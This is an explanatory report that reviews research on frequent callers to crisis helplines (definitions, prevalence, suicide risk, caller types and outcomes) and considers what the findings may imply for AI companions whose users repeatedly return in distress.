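# How AI companions should handle users who repeatedly turn to them in distress

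## What are frequent callers, and what has the question to do with AI companions?

A crisis line is a telephone, text or chat service that gives immediate support to people in distress or at risk of suicide. Most people who contact one do so once or a few times. A small group returns many times a month, some of them for years, and researchers usually call these people frequent callers. AI companions, which are conversational AI systems used for emotional support or company, now also have users who repeatedly return with the same distress. People who run crisis lines have argued for decades about how to respond to repeated contact, and the companies that make AI companions face a similar decision.

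### Crisis lines and the crisis intervention model

Crisis lines began in the 1950s, as home telephones spread through richer countries. *Preventing suicide* (2018), the World Health Organization's guide to setting up a crisis line, estimates that there are more than 1,000 worldwide. Callers usually pay nothing, or the price of a local call, and need not give a name. Services call the people who answer counsellors, helpers, volunteers or crisis supporters, among other titles; this report calls them all "responders". Some are mental health professionals, but many more are trained volunteers or trained paid workers without professional registration. Lifeline, Australia's largest crisis line, had more than 3,000 volunteers and some paid staff when Spittal, Fedyszyn and colleagues studied its call records for *Frequent callers to crisis helplines* (2015). The US Department of Veterans Affairs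 employs its responders, and had more than 1,000 of them in March 2025, according to *Veterans Crisis Line* (2025), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office.

Responders work in one of two broad styles. On some lines they follow a structure in which they ask about suicide, judge the risk, explore options and encourage the caller to act on one. On others they mostly listen, and leave the caller to work out what to do. According to WHO, most calls are motivated by a need to connect safely with another person, either in a crisis or "to meet a general emotional need". Calls of the second kind fit poorly with the theory behind most crisis lines.

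That theory is the crisis intervention model, the idea that a crisis is brief and needs short, immediate help rather than a continuing relationship. Spittal and colleagues define a crisis in the usual way, as a temporary state of psychological disequilibrium in which a person's ordinary ways of coping stop working. The *American Handbook of Psychiatry* traces the theory to the psychiatrists Erich Lindemann and Gerald Caplan. According to Iriss' *Exploring crisis intervention theory*, a summary for social workers, Caplan held that a crisis has a beginning, a middle and an end, and tends to last about six weeks. At first people fall back on familiar ways of coping, including ones that have failed them before.

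If this is right, the disturbance will pass, and the helper's task is to keep the person safe while it lasts, help them make a plan, and refer them to another service for whatever remains. Speed then matters more than continuity, which is why walk-in crisis units at US community mental health centres often capped treatment at six visits. Crisis lines went further, and most treat each call as a complete session.

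Responders are commonly trained to give immediate help and to avoid the kind of continuing relationship that a psychotherapist would build, according to Mishara, Côté and Dargis's *Systematic Review of Research and Interventions With Frequent Callers* (2023). In *Frequent Caller Management* (2026), a practice guide for its members, LifeLine International, the international federation of crisis lines, still tells services to keep their response to people who call often within crisis support and to leave continuous counselling to others.

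Someone who calls every evening does not fit this scheme. Some researchers take a return call as a sign that the first one helped, while others think it shows that the service has drifted from its purpose. A third view questions the assumption that crises are brief. *Frequent callers to telephone helplines* (Pirkis, Middleton and colleagues, 2016) argues that people who call often may have crises that do not resolve quickly, and that flare up under stress or after a particular trigger. Lifeline Australia's *Frequent Help Seeker Project Alpha Closure Report & Recommendations* (2025) similarly acknowledges that the framework its own responders use assumes a one-off interaction. People who called often had to retell their stories each time, and the conversations felt inauthentic because both sides had to act as if they were strangers.

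### Repeat callers and frequent callers

A repeat caller is anyone who contacts a crisis line more than once. A frequent caller is a repeat caller who makes contact above some set rate, which very few repeat callers do. The term "frequent caller" also includes people who text or chat.

Much of the research ignores the distinction. Mishara and colleagues found 27 studies presented as research on frequent callers. Nine gave no clear definition, nine counted everyone who called more than once during the study, and nine set a monthly rate, but the rates differed. A current Canadian project, University of Calgary's *Transforming Crisis Response for Familiar Voices*, attributes the shortage of good research on how to support frequent callers partly to the lack of a consistent definition. Mishara and Côté, who both worked on the review, repeated the complaint to US crisis line staff a year after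 it in *How to Help Frequent Callers to Suicide Prevention Helplines* (2024), and their own US studies used a higher threshold than the review had. The table converts the main thresholds to a monthly rate.

| Threshold | Contacts a month | Who used it |
|---|---|---|
| More than one call during the study | Any | 9 of the 27 studies that Mishara and colleagues reviewed |
| More than one call in 12 months | 0.2 | Pirkis and colleagues, for a national survey |
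| Once a week | About 4 | Pirkis and colleagues, for patients of family doctors |
| 8 calls a month | 8 | Mishara and colleagues, as the minimum for their review |
| More than 10 calls a month | Over 10 | University of Calgary |
| 48 calls in 90 days | 16 | Lifeline Australia, for its 2024 trial |
| 20 calls a month | 20 | Spittal and colleagues, for Lifeline's call records |
| More than 30 calls a month | Over 30 | Mishara and Côté, for the US national line |

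These numbers are conventions. Lifeline's 20 a month was a rule of thumb, and the review chose eight because no study that stated a rate had used a lower one. Pirkis and colleagues used three different thresholds in a single research programme, partly because of the data they had. For the patients of family doctors, they chose once a week because of how that study had collected its data. For the national survey of 8,841 adults, they had to group everyone who had called more than once in a year, because too few people had called at higher rates. In that survey, 90 adults had used telephone counselling in the past year, and 53% of those had done so more than once. Nearly half of these repeat callers had called exactly twice, so we can learn little from the group about people who call every night.

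A fixed rate can group very different callers together. Spittal and colleagues converted 20 calls in 30 days into a rate of 0.667 calls per day, then looked for any stretch of a caller's record, from one week to the full 549 days, that reached it. Over seven days, that rate comes to 4.7 calls, so someone who called five times in one bad week and never again would count as a frequent caller, as would someone who called daily for a year and a half. Because callers are anonymous, researchers also have to count phone numbers instead of people. Mishara and Côté found fewer frequent callers on the US line than its records had suggested, because services such as Skype route many people's calls through one number.

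The damage from mixing the groups shows most clearly in data from Open Up, a free text counselling service for people aged 11 to 35 in Hong Kong. Xu, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking and Profiling Repeated Users Over Time in Text-Based Counseling*, followed 26,910 users for a year from their first contact, and 9,286 of them came back. Instead of choosing a threshold, Xu and colleagues let a clustering algorithm group the returning users by three measures: the time between first and last contact, the number of contacts, and the number of days with a contact. Three groups emerged:

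- 6,002 episodic users, who typically made two contacts within a few days;
- 3,214 intermittent users, who typically made three contacts spread over about eight months;
- 70 persistent-intensive users, who typically made 115 contacts on 83 separate days.

An average over all 9,286 mostly reflects people who came two or three times, and it hides the 70. Based on each user's first session, the service rated 6% of one-time users and 8% of returning users as being at high or crisis risk of suicide, which looks like a trivial difference. Among the 70, the figure was 17%. That is only 12 people, so the percentage is rough, but a comparison of "repeat" with "one-time" users would not have shown it.

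Dilution of this kind may explain a contradiction in the older literature. When Pirkis and colleagues reviewed studies published up to 2012, suicidality seemed mostly unrelated to how often people called. The most common definition of a frequent caller in those studies was someone who had called more than once. In Lifeline's records, where the threshold was 20 calls a month, suicidality did predict frequent calling. Definitions may not fully explain the contradiction, because the studies differed in other ways too. Many of the early ones were small, and most dated from before 2000. Still, a finding that frequent callers are "no different" from other callers may depend on whom the study counted as frequent.

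Even a clear threshold groups people who have little in common. Some callers barely reach it, while others call 10 or 20 times as often. People also move across it. Of those who made more than 30 calls to the US line in one month, 45% fell below that number the next month, in some cases because the service had limited their calls.

### Labels for people, and a term for a behaviour

From the 1960s onwards, researchers usually used the phrase "chronic caller". Services and other authors have written of "repeat", "known" and "loyal" callers. More recent labels are kinder. The 988 Lifeline, the US national crisis line, calls them "familiar individuals", and its *Guidance for Supporting Familiar Individuals* (2020) reminds responders that the service wants these people to make contact, daily if need be. They are called "familiar voices" in Calgary and "frequent help seekers" at Lifeline Australia.

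The US Veterans Crisis Line has a category called "customers with complex needs". In 2017 the line set up a separate unit for people who call frequently, and the same unit takes callers who are abusive, sexually inappropriate or threatening to staff. According to GAO, the telephone system flags everyone in the category to the responder who answers. A veteran who has done nothing but call often therefore has the same designation as people who have threatened violence.

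LifeLine International tells its members to keep these groups apart, with a separate policy for abusive contact. Its guide treats frequent use as a behaviour, to direct attention to the pattern of contact and away from judgements about a person's motives or character. Staff should never regard people who call often as time wasters. Pirkis and colleagues had also treated frequent calling as a behaviour ten years earlier, giving the further reason that it is evidence of unmet needs. The figures on movement across the threshold offer some empirical support for this approach, since nearly half of frequent callers drop below the threshold within a month, which makes frequent calling a poor basis for defining a type of person.

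The behavioural language has a slant, though, because treating frequent calling as the problem makes fewer calls look like success. The guide recommends that managers set realistic targets for reducing frequent use. Mishara and colleagues object that researchers have counted calls but rarely asked whether the callers got better. "Frequent caller" remains the most common term in the research, and it is tolerable as long as it means someone who currently calls often.

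### AI companions

An AI companion is a conversational AI that someone uses for emotional support or company. Some products, such as Replika, are marketed as companions. General chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are not, but they count when people use them that way. Someone may ask a chatbot about a tax form in the afternoon and write to it about loneliness or suicide that night, and a definition based on marketing would leave out the second conversation. A "crisis conversation" is one in which the user discloses suicidal thoughts, self-harm or distress beyond their ability to cope. Many emotional conversations are much less serious.

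Users who repeatedly turn to an AI companion in distress resemble frequent callers in that they return many times, often with the same trouble, to a source of help that may have no separate plan for the tenth conversation. The research on frequent callers observed people talking or writing to human responders, so whatever it implies for AI companions is an inference until somebody tests it on AI. The thresholds, for example, are hard to carry over, because twenty contacts a month is exceptional on a crisis line but ordinary for someone who uses a chatbot at work. A comparable measure for AI would presumably have to count only crisis conversations, or at least only conversations about distress.

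The two kinds of service also differ in how they work. An AI companion is available at any hour. Crisis lines aim to be, but some lack the staff. An AI companion has no queue, although outages and caps on free use can interrupt a conversation. Crisis lines do have queues, and Lifeline answered 83% of the crisis calls it received in 2014. Nextgov's *National crisis and support hotline operations remained consistent despite staffing cuts* (2026) reported that response times on the 988 Lifeline held steady for calls in fiscal 2025 but varied widely for texts and chats. A crisis line usually treats each contact as new, though some centres circulate notes about people they know. An AI companion may carry details from one conversation into the next, depending on the product and the user's settings. Charities, community groups and governments run most crisis lines, while most AI companions belong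 to companies that earn money from subscriptions, advertising or other sales. A person who contacts a crisis line reaches another human being, whereas software generates an AI companion's replies, ordinarily with no human following the conversation.

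## Who contacts crisis lines again and again, and why?

Frequent callers are a small share of the people who contact crisis lines but make a large share of the calls. Most of what researchers know about them comes from a few Australian studies, especially a programme that Lifeline's research foundation commissioned from the University of Melbourne.

### How many calls do they make?

As part of that programme, Spittal and colleagues analysed Lifeline's call records from December 2011 to May 2013. After they removed hang-ups, very short calls, blocked numbers and calls that were not about a crisis, 411,725 calls from 98,174 callers remained. Of these callers, 2,594 (3%) reached the rate of 20 calls a month at some point. They made 247,547 calls, or 60% of the total, averaging about 95 calls each, compared with 1.7 for everyone else. More than three-quarters of all callers called once.

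Ninety-five calls in 18 months is about five a month, well below the threshold. Someone who called 20 times a month throughout would have made about 366 calls, so at most about a quarter of the frequent callers can have kept up that rate for the whole period. The rest must have called heavily for a while and much less, or not at all, at other times. This fits the pattern on the US line, where callers moved above and below the threshold.

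In October 2020, 185 callers each contacted the US national line at least 30 times, according to Mishara and Côté. They made 11,255 calls in total, or about two a day each. They were 0.2% of callers and made 7% of calls. This count used a higher threshold than Spittal and colleagues did and covered a single month, whereas Spittal and colleagues counted every call over 18 months from anyone who had ever reached their lower threshold. The gap between 7% and 60% is therefore not evidence that the countries differ.

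Samaritans Ireland, whose volunteers mainly listen, has a still more extreme group of callers. *Predicting Caller Type From a Mental Health and Well-Being Helpline* (Grigorash, O'Neill and colleagues, 2018) used a clustering algorithm to group the 53,629 people who made 1.387 million answered calls from 2013 to 2016. The algorithm grouped callers by how many calls they made, how long the calls lasted on average, and how much the length varied. The last two columns below are calculated from the paper's averages. The talk-time figures are rough because each is one average multiplied by another.

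| Group | Callers | Average calls each | Average call | Share of calls | Share of talk time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite prolific | 40 | 11,042 | 3 minutes | 32% | 9% |
| Standard prolific | 7,895 | 89 | 16 minutes | 50% | 70% |
| Unpredictable | 2,727 | 25 | 31 minutes | 5% | 13% |
| Typical | 35,218 | 5 | 5 minutes | 12% | 6% |
| One-off | 7,749 | 1 | 36 minutes | 1% | 2% |

According to the table in Grigorash and colleagues' paper, the 40 heaviest callers made about 32% of the calls, although the text says 20%. At 11,042 calls each, they made about 442,000 of the 1.387 million calls, and the table's five groups add up to the right total. A later analysis gives a similar share. *Behavior of Callers to a Crisis Helpline* (Turkington, Mulvenna and colleagues, 2020) examined four weeks in early 2020, when 35 callers averaged 425 calls each, which works out to 36% of all calls.

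A group's share of calls can be a poor measure of how much of a service's time it takes up. The 40 most frequent Irish callers mostly made very short calls, so they probably took up less than a tenth of the volunteers' talking time. Most of that time went to the 7,895 "standard prolific" callers, who averaged about two calls a month over the period. Few of them would count as frequent callers by the usual thresholds, unless they called in bursts. A policy aimed only at the most extreme callers would therefore leave most of the volunteers' workload unchanged.

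All these counts treat each phone number as one person. When several people share a number, as Skype users did on the US line, they appear in the records as one very frequent caller, so even the figure of 185 may be too high. A phone in a hostel or on a hospital ward would have the same effect. A frequent caller who uses several phones appears as several occasional callers. The counts also miss people who withhold their number. Spittal and colleagues had to drop them, and about 20% of calls to Samaritans Ireland carried no caller ID. Shared numbers are most likely to distort the highest figures. The 40 Irish callers averaged about eight answered calls a day for almost four years, and some of them could be shared lines.

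### Health, work and isolation

In Lifeline's records, men, transgender callers and people who had never married were more likely to be frequent callers. The odds rose with age until 55 to 64 and then fell. Call records contain little else about people's lives, so the Melbourne team also asked callers directly.

Middleton's team surveyed callers to two Lifeline centres during 54 four-hour shifts in 2015 (*Frequent Users of Crisis Helplines*, 2017). Responders invited callers to take part at the end of a call, and 315 people completed the survey. Of these, 69 (22%) said they had called at least 20 times in the past month. This share is far higher than the 3% in the call records because the survey sampled calls, and people who call often are more likely to be on the line during any given shift.

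The clearest difference was in ability to work. Of the frequent callers, 55% said that sickness or disability prevented them from working, compared with 35% of those who had called 2 to 19 times in a month and 19% of those who had called once. Frequent callers were also much more likely to live alone than one-time callers (61% against 38%), but only slightly more likely than the middle group (57%).

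The team also had data on a cohort of patients with depressive symptoms, whom researchers had recruited through 30 general practices in the state of Victoria. Over one year, 713 of them answered questions about their use of telephone helplines. Only 16 reported calling once a week or more in any three-month period, and just six of those did so in more than one period. The odds of heavier use were:

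- 2.4 times as high for people who lived alone;
- about three times as high for those who struggled on their income, had a chronic disease or felt very bothered by having nobody to confide in;
- between four and five times as high for those with anxiety, major depression or suicidal thoughts;
- 11 times as high for those taking antipsychotic medication.

These ratios mainly describe who calls a helpline at all, rather than who calls often, because the sample included so few frequent callers. The statistical model placed people on a three-step scale: 654 who never called, 43 who called occasionally and 16 who called often. Middleton also calculated each ratio separately, without adjusting for the others, so we cannot tell whether, say, living alone matters once depression is taken into account.

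The national survey compared people who had called more than once in a year with those who had called once, but it included only 90 callers in total. The repeat callers were more likely to have an anxiety disorder and twice as likely to be unemployed (72% against 36%), but no more likely to live alone. Few of them called often.

Most frequent callers already receive some health care and find that it leaves a need unmet, contrary to an older explanation that they call because they lack access to care. In the cohort, people who used helplines more also made more visits to psychologists, psychiatrists and emergency departments, and were more likely to see several family doctors. People who were unhappy with their access to health services had four times the odds of heavier helpline use. Middleton interviewed 19 frequent callers, of whom 16 had a regular family doctor and only two said they had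 no regular health professional. AI users may differ, but if the same is true of people who return to an AI companion in distress, advice to "see a professional" will often be redundant.

Mishara and colleagues drew their own profile from the nine studies that set a clear threshold for frequent calling. They concluded that frequent callers have much in common with other callers, though they may be more anxious, use more mental health services and have lived through more traumatic events. In one of the nine studies, from 1988, responders rated frequent callers as more hostile, controlling and self-focused than typical callers, and less tactful. These ratings partly reflect how responders felt about the calls, so they are weak evidence about the callers' character.

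### Are frequent callers at higher risk of suicide?

Some crisis line staff have believed that people who call constantly are lonely or bored but not really suicidal. Researchers have reached conflicting conclusions about this, sometimes within the same team. The Melbourne group's 2014 review found mostly no link between suicidality and frequent calling. Spittal and colleagues, a team that included all four people who wrote that review, later found one. Mishara and colleagues put the risk among Lifeline's frequent callers at about twice that of other callers. Yet when Mishara and Côté summarised their review for US crisis line staff, they said frequent callers were at risk "as often" as others.

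Different thresholds probably explain part of the conflict, and measurement may explain some of the rest. Lifeline's data on suicide came from what responders recorded during calls. A person who calls 95 times gives responders 95 chances to record suicidal thoughts, so combining the calls by caller could make frequent callers look more suicidal than others even if they were no more suicidal on any given day.

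Data from Open Up, a Hong Kong text service, help to check this because Xu and colleagues compared users on their first session alone. Software scanned each session for words and phrases linked to seven factors. Five, including suicidal thoughts, a plan and past attempts, raised the risk score, while social support and the use of health services lowered it. The total gave a risk level, which counsellors could correct. Even in their first session, 17% of the 70 heaviest users were at high or crisis risk, compared with 8% of all returning users. But the 95% confidence interval for the 17% runs from roughly 10% to 28%, so the true difference could be anywhere from slight to very large. Longer sessions also give the software more words to match, which could affect the score.

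The evidence leans towards somewhat higher risk among the heaviest users, but it isn't firm enough to put a number on. None of these studies supports the idea that frequent callers are at lower risk. Individuals differ a great deal, however. Three of Middleton's 19 interviewees had first called Lifeline because they were having suicidal thoughts for the first time, while four said they had never had any. A long record of calls is therefore no reason for a responder to discount what someone says about suicide during the current call. The same presumably holds for an AI companion, although this is an inference.

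### The reasons callers give

The 2015 survey asked callers what had prompted that day's call and let them choose as many reasons as they liked.

| Reason | 20 or more calls in the past month | 2 to 19 calls | One call |
|---|---|---|---|
| I regularly call to talk about how I am feeling | 86% | 63% | 24% |
| Feeling very nervous, anxious or depressed | 70% | 65% | 67% |
| Nobody else to talk to | 59% | 75% | 62% |
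| In an immediate crisis | 39% | 36% | 34% |
| Not much hope about the future | 30% | 27% | 30% |
| A health professional suggested it | 19% | 19% | 11% |
| Usual health professional not available | 13% | 20% | 14% |
| A relative or friend suggested it | 7% | 6% | 10% |

Middleton stresses the top row, the only reason that clearly separated the groups. After adjustment for age, sex, work and living alone, people who chose it had almost seven times the odds of calling more often. But that reason includes the words "I regularly call", so frequent callers were likely to choose it anyway. The other rows are more informative because they barely differ between the groups. Frequent callers reported an immediate crisis about as often as people who had called once, and were, if anything, less likely to say they had nobody else to talk to. Only nine of the 69 gave regularly calling to talk about their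 feelings as their only reason.

The 39% figure may be too low because the survey left out some of the most distressed calls. Responders did not offer it to people they judged to be in immediate crisis or too unwell to take part. This exclusion applied to every group, and there is no way to know whether it excluded frequent callers at a higher rate than others.

Middleton then interviewed 19 of the 69 by telephone. They called for company and advice, for help with mental illness, and about painful events such as childhood abuse, violence and bereavement, many of them years in the past. One man over 65 said he had called about the same problem 50 years earlier.

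They also said Lifeline was easy to return to because someone would answer at any hour and they could talk about any subject, whereas some specialised services had turned them away because their problem did not fit. Nearly all mentioned the variety of responders. If a call went badly, they could hang up, ring again and expect to reach somebody else. One young man had called about once a month when he first became suicidal, and five years later he was calling three to five times a day. A woman said she had recently begun to call often because a responder had advised her to ring at the first warning signs, before she felt suicidal.

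Pirkis and colleagues conclude that crisis lines reinforce frequent calling by allowing unlimited anonymous calls. The interviews make this plausible, but they are the recollections of 19 people who were still calling. To test the claim, researchers would also need to study people who had the same access and stopped. AI companions have several features that these callers valued. They are available at any hour, accept almost any subject and let the user start again at once. Those features could plausibly encourage repeated use of AI companions too, but the Lifeline research did not test this.

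### Types of frequent caller

Three research teams have tried to divide people who return into types. The Melbourne team did so from what interviewees told them, and found three patterns:

- **Reactive:** something upsetting happens and the person calls, perhaps several times that day, then calls little or not at all when life is calm. Nine interviewees described this.
- **Support-seeking:** the person calls when they want emotional support and have nobody else to give it. Nine described this.
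- **Dependent:** the person calls every day as part of a routine, whatever is happening. Six described this.

Pirkis and colleagues present these as three "distinct types" of caller and label the last group "addicted". Middleton, reporting the same interviews, describes them as behaviours and says that five people showed both reactive and support-seeking calling. Her thesis's participant list shows only four, which suggests that the two were hard to tell apart. The word "addiction" came from the young man who said "it's like an addiction, that's why I keep calling". It fits his own account, but six interviews are too few to establish a type. Five of the six were men, compared with seven of all 19 interviewees, and nobody has checked whether this holds more widely. The three patterns are best treated as hypotheses about why people call.

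The Irish groups are based on far more data but contain no information about why people call. Grigorash and colleagues hoped to predict heavy use from a person's first few calls, so they needed groups that a computer could recognise from call logs. Their algorithm returns however many groups the researcher requests. They chose five because five groups captured 74% of the variation between callers, compared with 54% for three, and adding more brought only modest gains. The tiny group of extremely heavy callers appeared whichever number they tried, and again in each separate year, so that group is robust. The boundaries between the other four are more a matter of convenience. Turkington and colleagues also reported five types, but they chose that number in advance, based on earlier work, so their result does not confirm that five is the right number.

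The three Hong Kong groups (episodic, intermittent and persistent-intensive) also come from contact records, but Xu and colleagues could compare them with what users said in their sessions. Heavier users were more likely to name a mental disorder as their main concern. This typology is the most useful of the three for separating a short crisis from a long-standing pattern, and its two large groups include thousands of users. The persistent-intensive group is far smaller and comes entirely from one service for young people. Xu and colleagues also had to identify users by phone number, social media account or internet address, so a person who switched from the website to WhatsApp would have been counted as two people, perhaps both classed as episodic.

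No study has yet combined interviews with the call records of the same people. Middleton could not check her interviewees' accounts against Lifeline's logs for privacy reasons, and the Irish and Hong Kong researchers did not ask users why they came back. It is therefore unclear whether the persistent-intensive users in Hong Kong resemble the "dependent" callers in the Australian interviews. A person who makes contact on 83 days in a year might be dependent on the service, but might equally have had 83 bad days. Companies that run AI companions would face the same problem if they tried to infer dependence from how often someone returns.

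## Do frequent callers get better?

Nobody knows whether calling helps frequent callers in the long run. In the few studies that looked, most frequent callers did not noticeably improve, either during a call or over a month. But none of those studies compared them with similar people who had no line to call. Results for callers in general are better, though that evidence is also weak.

### Results for callers in general

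Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner (2020), in *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, reviewed 33 studies published between 1990 and 2018 and judged 80% of them to be at high risk of bias. About half measured only what happened during the contact or at its end. Typically, someone rated the caller's mood at the start and end of a call, with no comparison group, so some of the improvement might have happened without the call. Many studies also left out the callers at highest risk. Only two were randomised trials. One tested a training course for responders and the other compared four programmes for callers, so neither compared people who called with people who could not. A newer review, *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, included nine telephone studies. All nine found less suicidal distress after calls, but they measured it in very different ways.

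The most favourable figures come from callers themselves. Gould, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)*, interviewed 437 suicidal adults an average of 13 days after they called the US national line. Almost all (98%) said the call had helped, and 88% said it had stopped them from killing themselves, at least to some extent. But 41% had had suicidal thoughts since the call. The sample may favour satisfied callers, because responders chose whom to invite and did not approach anyone who needed emergency services. Callers also cannot know what they would have done if nobody had answered.

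An earlier study from the same group, *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 2* (2007), assessed 1,085 suicidal callers during their calls and 380 of them again within three weeks. Their intent to die fell during the call but did not keep falling afterwards, and 43% had suicidal thoughts again. In one study that Hoffberg and colleagues reviewed, only 42% of 654 callers followed through when a responder referred them to health care, including 77% of those already in treatment and 26% of the rest.

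Suicide deaths are a more objective measure. *Suicide Mortality Among Adolescents and Young Adults* (Patel, Liu and Jena, 2026) compared suicides after the US line switched to 988 in July 2022 with the number predicted from earlier trends. Through December 2024, there were 4,372 fewer suicides than predicted among people aged 15 to 34, a difference of 11%, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *4 Years Later, 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Shows Successes and Opportunities* (2026). AJMC (2026), a medical news site, reported that the drop was only 4.5% among people aged 65 or older, who use the line less, and that England, which had no comparable launch, saw no similar fall among young people.

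Both comparisons suggest that 988 saved lives, but the differences between states are harder to interpret. Deaths fell most in the ten states where use of the line grew most, but they also fell by about 11% in the ten where it grew least. Michiko Ueda-Ballmer, a mental health policy researcher at Syracuse University, pointed out in Scientific American that states with high uptake may also have invested more in other suicide prevention.

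We can learn little about frequent callers from these studies. Gould's team did not break down its interview results by how often people called, and an average over all callers mainly describes those who call once or twice. The 988 study counted deaths in whole populations. Frequent callers were only 0.2% of the US line's callers in October 2020, so their death rate could have doubled or halved without visibly changing the total. The study also focused on people under 35, whereas frequent callers to Lifeline in Australia were most often in late middle age.

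### Three studies of frequent callers in the US

Mishara and Côté have come closest to answering the question. Their three studies covered people who called the US line more than 30 times a month.

Researchers assessed 210 calls, the first and last of the month from each of 105 frequent callers. The only statistically significant change from the beginning to the end of a call was that fewer callers were apprehensive. Callers' reasons for ringing, emotions and reactions were very similar in the first and last calls of the month.

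This design could easily miss an improvement over the month. People tend to call when they feel bad, so the design compares two bad moments and leaves out the time between them. Someone whose bad evenings had become rarer might sound just as upset on the second call as on the first. A month is also a short time for people who may have been calling for years.

The second study used a survey after calls. It drew 113 responses, 36 of them from 17 frequent callers, and Mishara and Côté do not specify which group their percentages describe. Every percentage matches a whole number of responses out of 36, which would be an unlikely coincidence if they covered all 113, so they are probably the frequent callers' answers. If so:

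- 36% disagreed that the call had made them feel better, calmer or more relaxed, 39% somewhat agreed and 25% completely agreed;
- 47% disagreed that they had more control over their suicidal thoughts;
- 42% felt no better equipped to cope;
- 36% did not come away feeling that the responder had listened, understood and shown respect.

These figures look far worse than the 98% in Gould's interviews, but the two teams asked different questions and recruited people differently. Also, with only 17 frequent callers, two or three unhappy people could shift the percentages a lot.

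The third study followed individuals more closely. Mishara and Côté chose 24 frequent callers at random and assessed 318 of their calls, taking up to 20 calls of more than three minutes from each person. Fifteen callers (63%) showed no noticeable change and three improved markedly. The other six presumably changed slightly or got worse. The conversations were often difficult, and half of the callers rejected every suggestion. Yet 19 of the 24 appreciated at least some of their calls. For 11 of them, these were calls in which the responder seemed sincerely interested and keen to discuss whatever the caller wanted.

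The next month, 45% of the frequent callers fell below the threshold, but this is poor evidence that they had recovered. The line had limited some callers' use of the service, and others may have changed phones, gone into hospital or died. Also, when people are selected because they have just had an unusually heavy month, many will call less the next month even if nothing in their lives has changed, an effect known as regression to the mean.

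### What responders did on the better calls

In the first US study, callers became more resourceful between the first two and last two minutes of a call when responders validated their emotions, asked what resources they had and told them what to do. They became less confused when responders asked about resources and coping strategies and suggested solutions. They were more likely to say thank you when responders gave moral support and invited them to call back if needed. In the survey, too, people felt better after calls in which responders gave moral support or talked about their own experiences.

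Responders explored the caller's problem in 85% of calls, but they expressed no empathy in 47% of calls and expressed it only once in another 20%. Mishara and Côté thought the empathetic calls were more helpful, but there were too few to confirm this statistically. Responders concentrated on that day's situation and on what the caller would do after hanging up, so they often handled a minor problem as though it were a crisis. The three studies therefore mostly show how frequent callers fare when responders apply the crisis intervention model to problems that have lasted for years. The same callers might or might not do better with another approach.

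The findings on advice are hard to reconcile. In one study, telling callers what to do was associated with more resourcefulness, but in another, half of the callers rejected all suggestions. Perhaps responders gave more advice to people who were already receptive. Mishara and Côté recommend that responders stop pressing solutions on callers who resist them.

It is also uncertain whether warmth causes better outcomes, since some callers are easier to be warm towards. Gould, Pisani and colleagues (2022), in *Crisis text-line interventions*, analysed surveys from 85,877 people who had used Crisis Text Line, a US text service. Those who felt that their responder was genuinely concerned had 24 times the odds of finding the conversation helpful. This was by far the strongest association in the study, but people who are pleased with a conversation tend to rate everything about it highly.

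The training trial in Hoffberg and colleagues' review is better evidence that responders' conduct affects callers. Centres in the US network adopted a course in suicide intervention skills at different times, and observers monitored 1,507 calls. Callers who reached a trained responder had 1.7 times the odds of becoming less suicidal during the call. They also seemed less depressed, less overwhelmed and more hopeful. The review gives no separate result for frequent callers.

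### Do people who call more benefit less?

Several studies have compared frequent or repeat users with others. In *Effects of Different Telephone Intervention Styles with Suicidal Callers* (Mishara and Daigle, 1997), observers listened to 617 calls from 263 suicidal people at two centres in Quebec. About a quarter of the callers were "chronic", meaning long-time frequent callers with recurring problems. Suicidal urgency fell in 24% of calls from chronic callers and 35% of calls from others.

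However, the volunteers who took the calls rated urgency themselves, and a volunteer who knows a caller may expect little change and record little. Independent observers rated depression, which fell in 12% of chronic callers' calls and 17% of other calls, a difference that was not statistically significant. Chronic callers were also more likely to end a call by agreeing to stay in touch and not to attempt suicide (79% against 49%), though they may simply have known the routine.

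Mishara and Daigle also sorted the volunteers' replies by style. Some volunteers mainly accepted and encouraged what the caller said, an approach the psychologist Carl Rogers made popular, while others asked more questions and gave more advice. Greater use of the accepting style was associated with larger falls in depression among both chronic and other callers, but with falling urgency only among callers who were not chronic. Even the least directive volunteers asked about suicide risk and proposed an agreement, so the study compared more and less directive calls and did not test listening alone.

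Crisis Text Line's survey has much larger numbers. The middle column covers only texters whom the responder had recorded as having suicidal thoughts.

| Conversations in one year | More suicidal afterwards | Felt the responder was genuinely concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9% | 83.5% |
| 2 to 10 | 6.8% | 84.0% |
| More than 10 | 10.3% | 83.0% |

After adjustment for age, symptoms, suicide risk and other factors, the heaviest users' odds of a worse suicidal state were 2.7 times those of people who texted once. Colder treatment is unlikely to explain this, because all three groups felt about equally cared for (last column).

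These results don't show that the service stops working with repetition. Gould and colleagues used each person's first conversation with a completed survey but counted conversations over the whole year, so many of the heaviest users may have rated an early conversation, before most of their others had taken place. People who felt worse after an early conversation may also have been more likely to need another. The heaviest group includes anyone who texted about once a month, far below the usual thresholds for frequent calling, and only 22.5% of texters answered the survey.

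Interviews give some idea of why people return to a service they don't find very helpful. LaForge, Teo and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences and Perceptions of Crisis Text Services*, spoke to 39 people in Oregon aged 18 to 25 who had had suicidal thoughts. Twenty-six had used a crisis text service, at least eight of them seven or more times. Repeat users called the services "hit or miss" or "a mixed bag". Several disliked replies that seemed scripted. One had asked a responder not to suggest breathing exercises, because they hadn't worked before, but the responder suggested them anyway.

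Another interviewee, whom LaForge and colleagues call Wyn, got little from the conversations but kept texting, because in a bad moment Wyn turned to whatever help came to mind first. Wyn found it steadying just to recognise the need for help and ask for it. LaForge and colleagues write that nobody reported that texting had worsened their distress, but they also quote a participant who said it had made them feel "slightly worse" as a teenager. People may return to AI companions for similar reasons, although this is an inference. If they do, a company cannot treat a user's return as evidence that the last conversation helped.

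### Separating need from effect

The poor results among frequent callers could mean that calling does little for them, or that people with the most serious and lasting problems call the most. The second explanation is at least partly true. Pirkis and colleagues found that frequent calling in Lifeline's records was associated with suicidality, self-harm, mental health problems and domestic violence. People with those problems would probably do worse than others over any given month, with or without a crisis line.

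Sicker people get more treatment, so treatment can look harmful, a problem medical researchers call confounding by indication. In Gould and colleagues' telephone interviews, 50% of the callers who were seeing a mental health professional had suicidal thoughts again after the call, compared with 33% of those who were not. Gould and colleagues suggest this may be because people in treatment have more chronic problems. The same reasoning applies to people who call every day.

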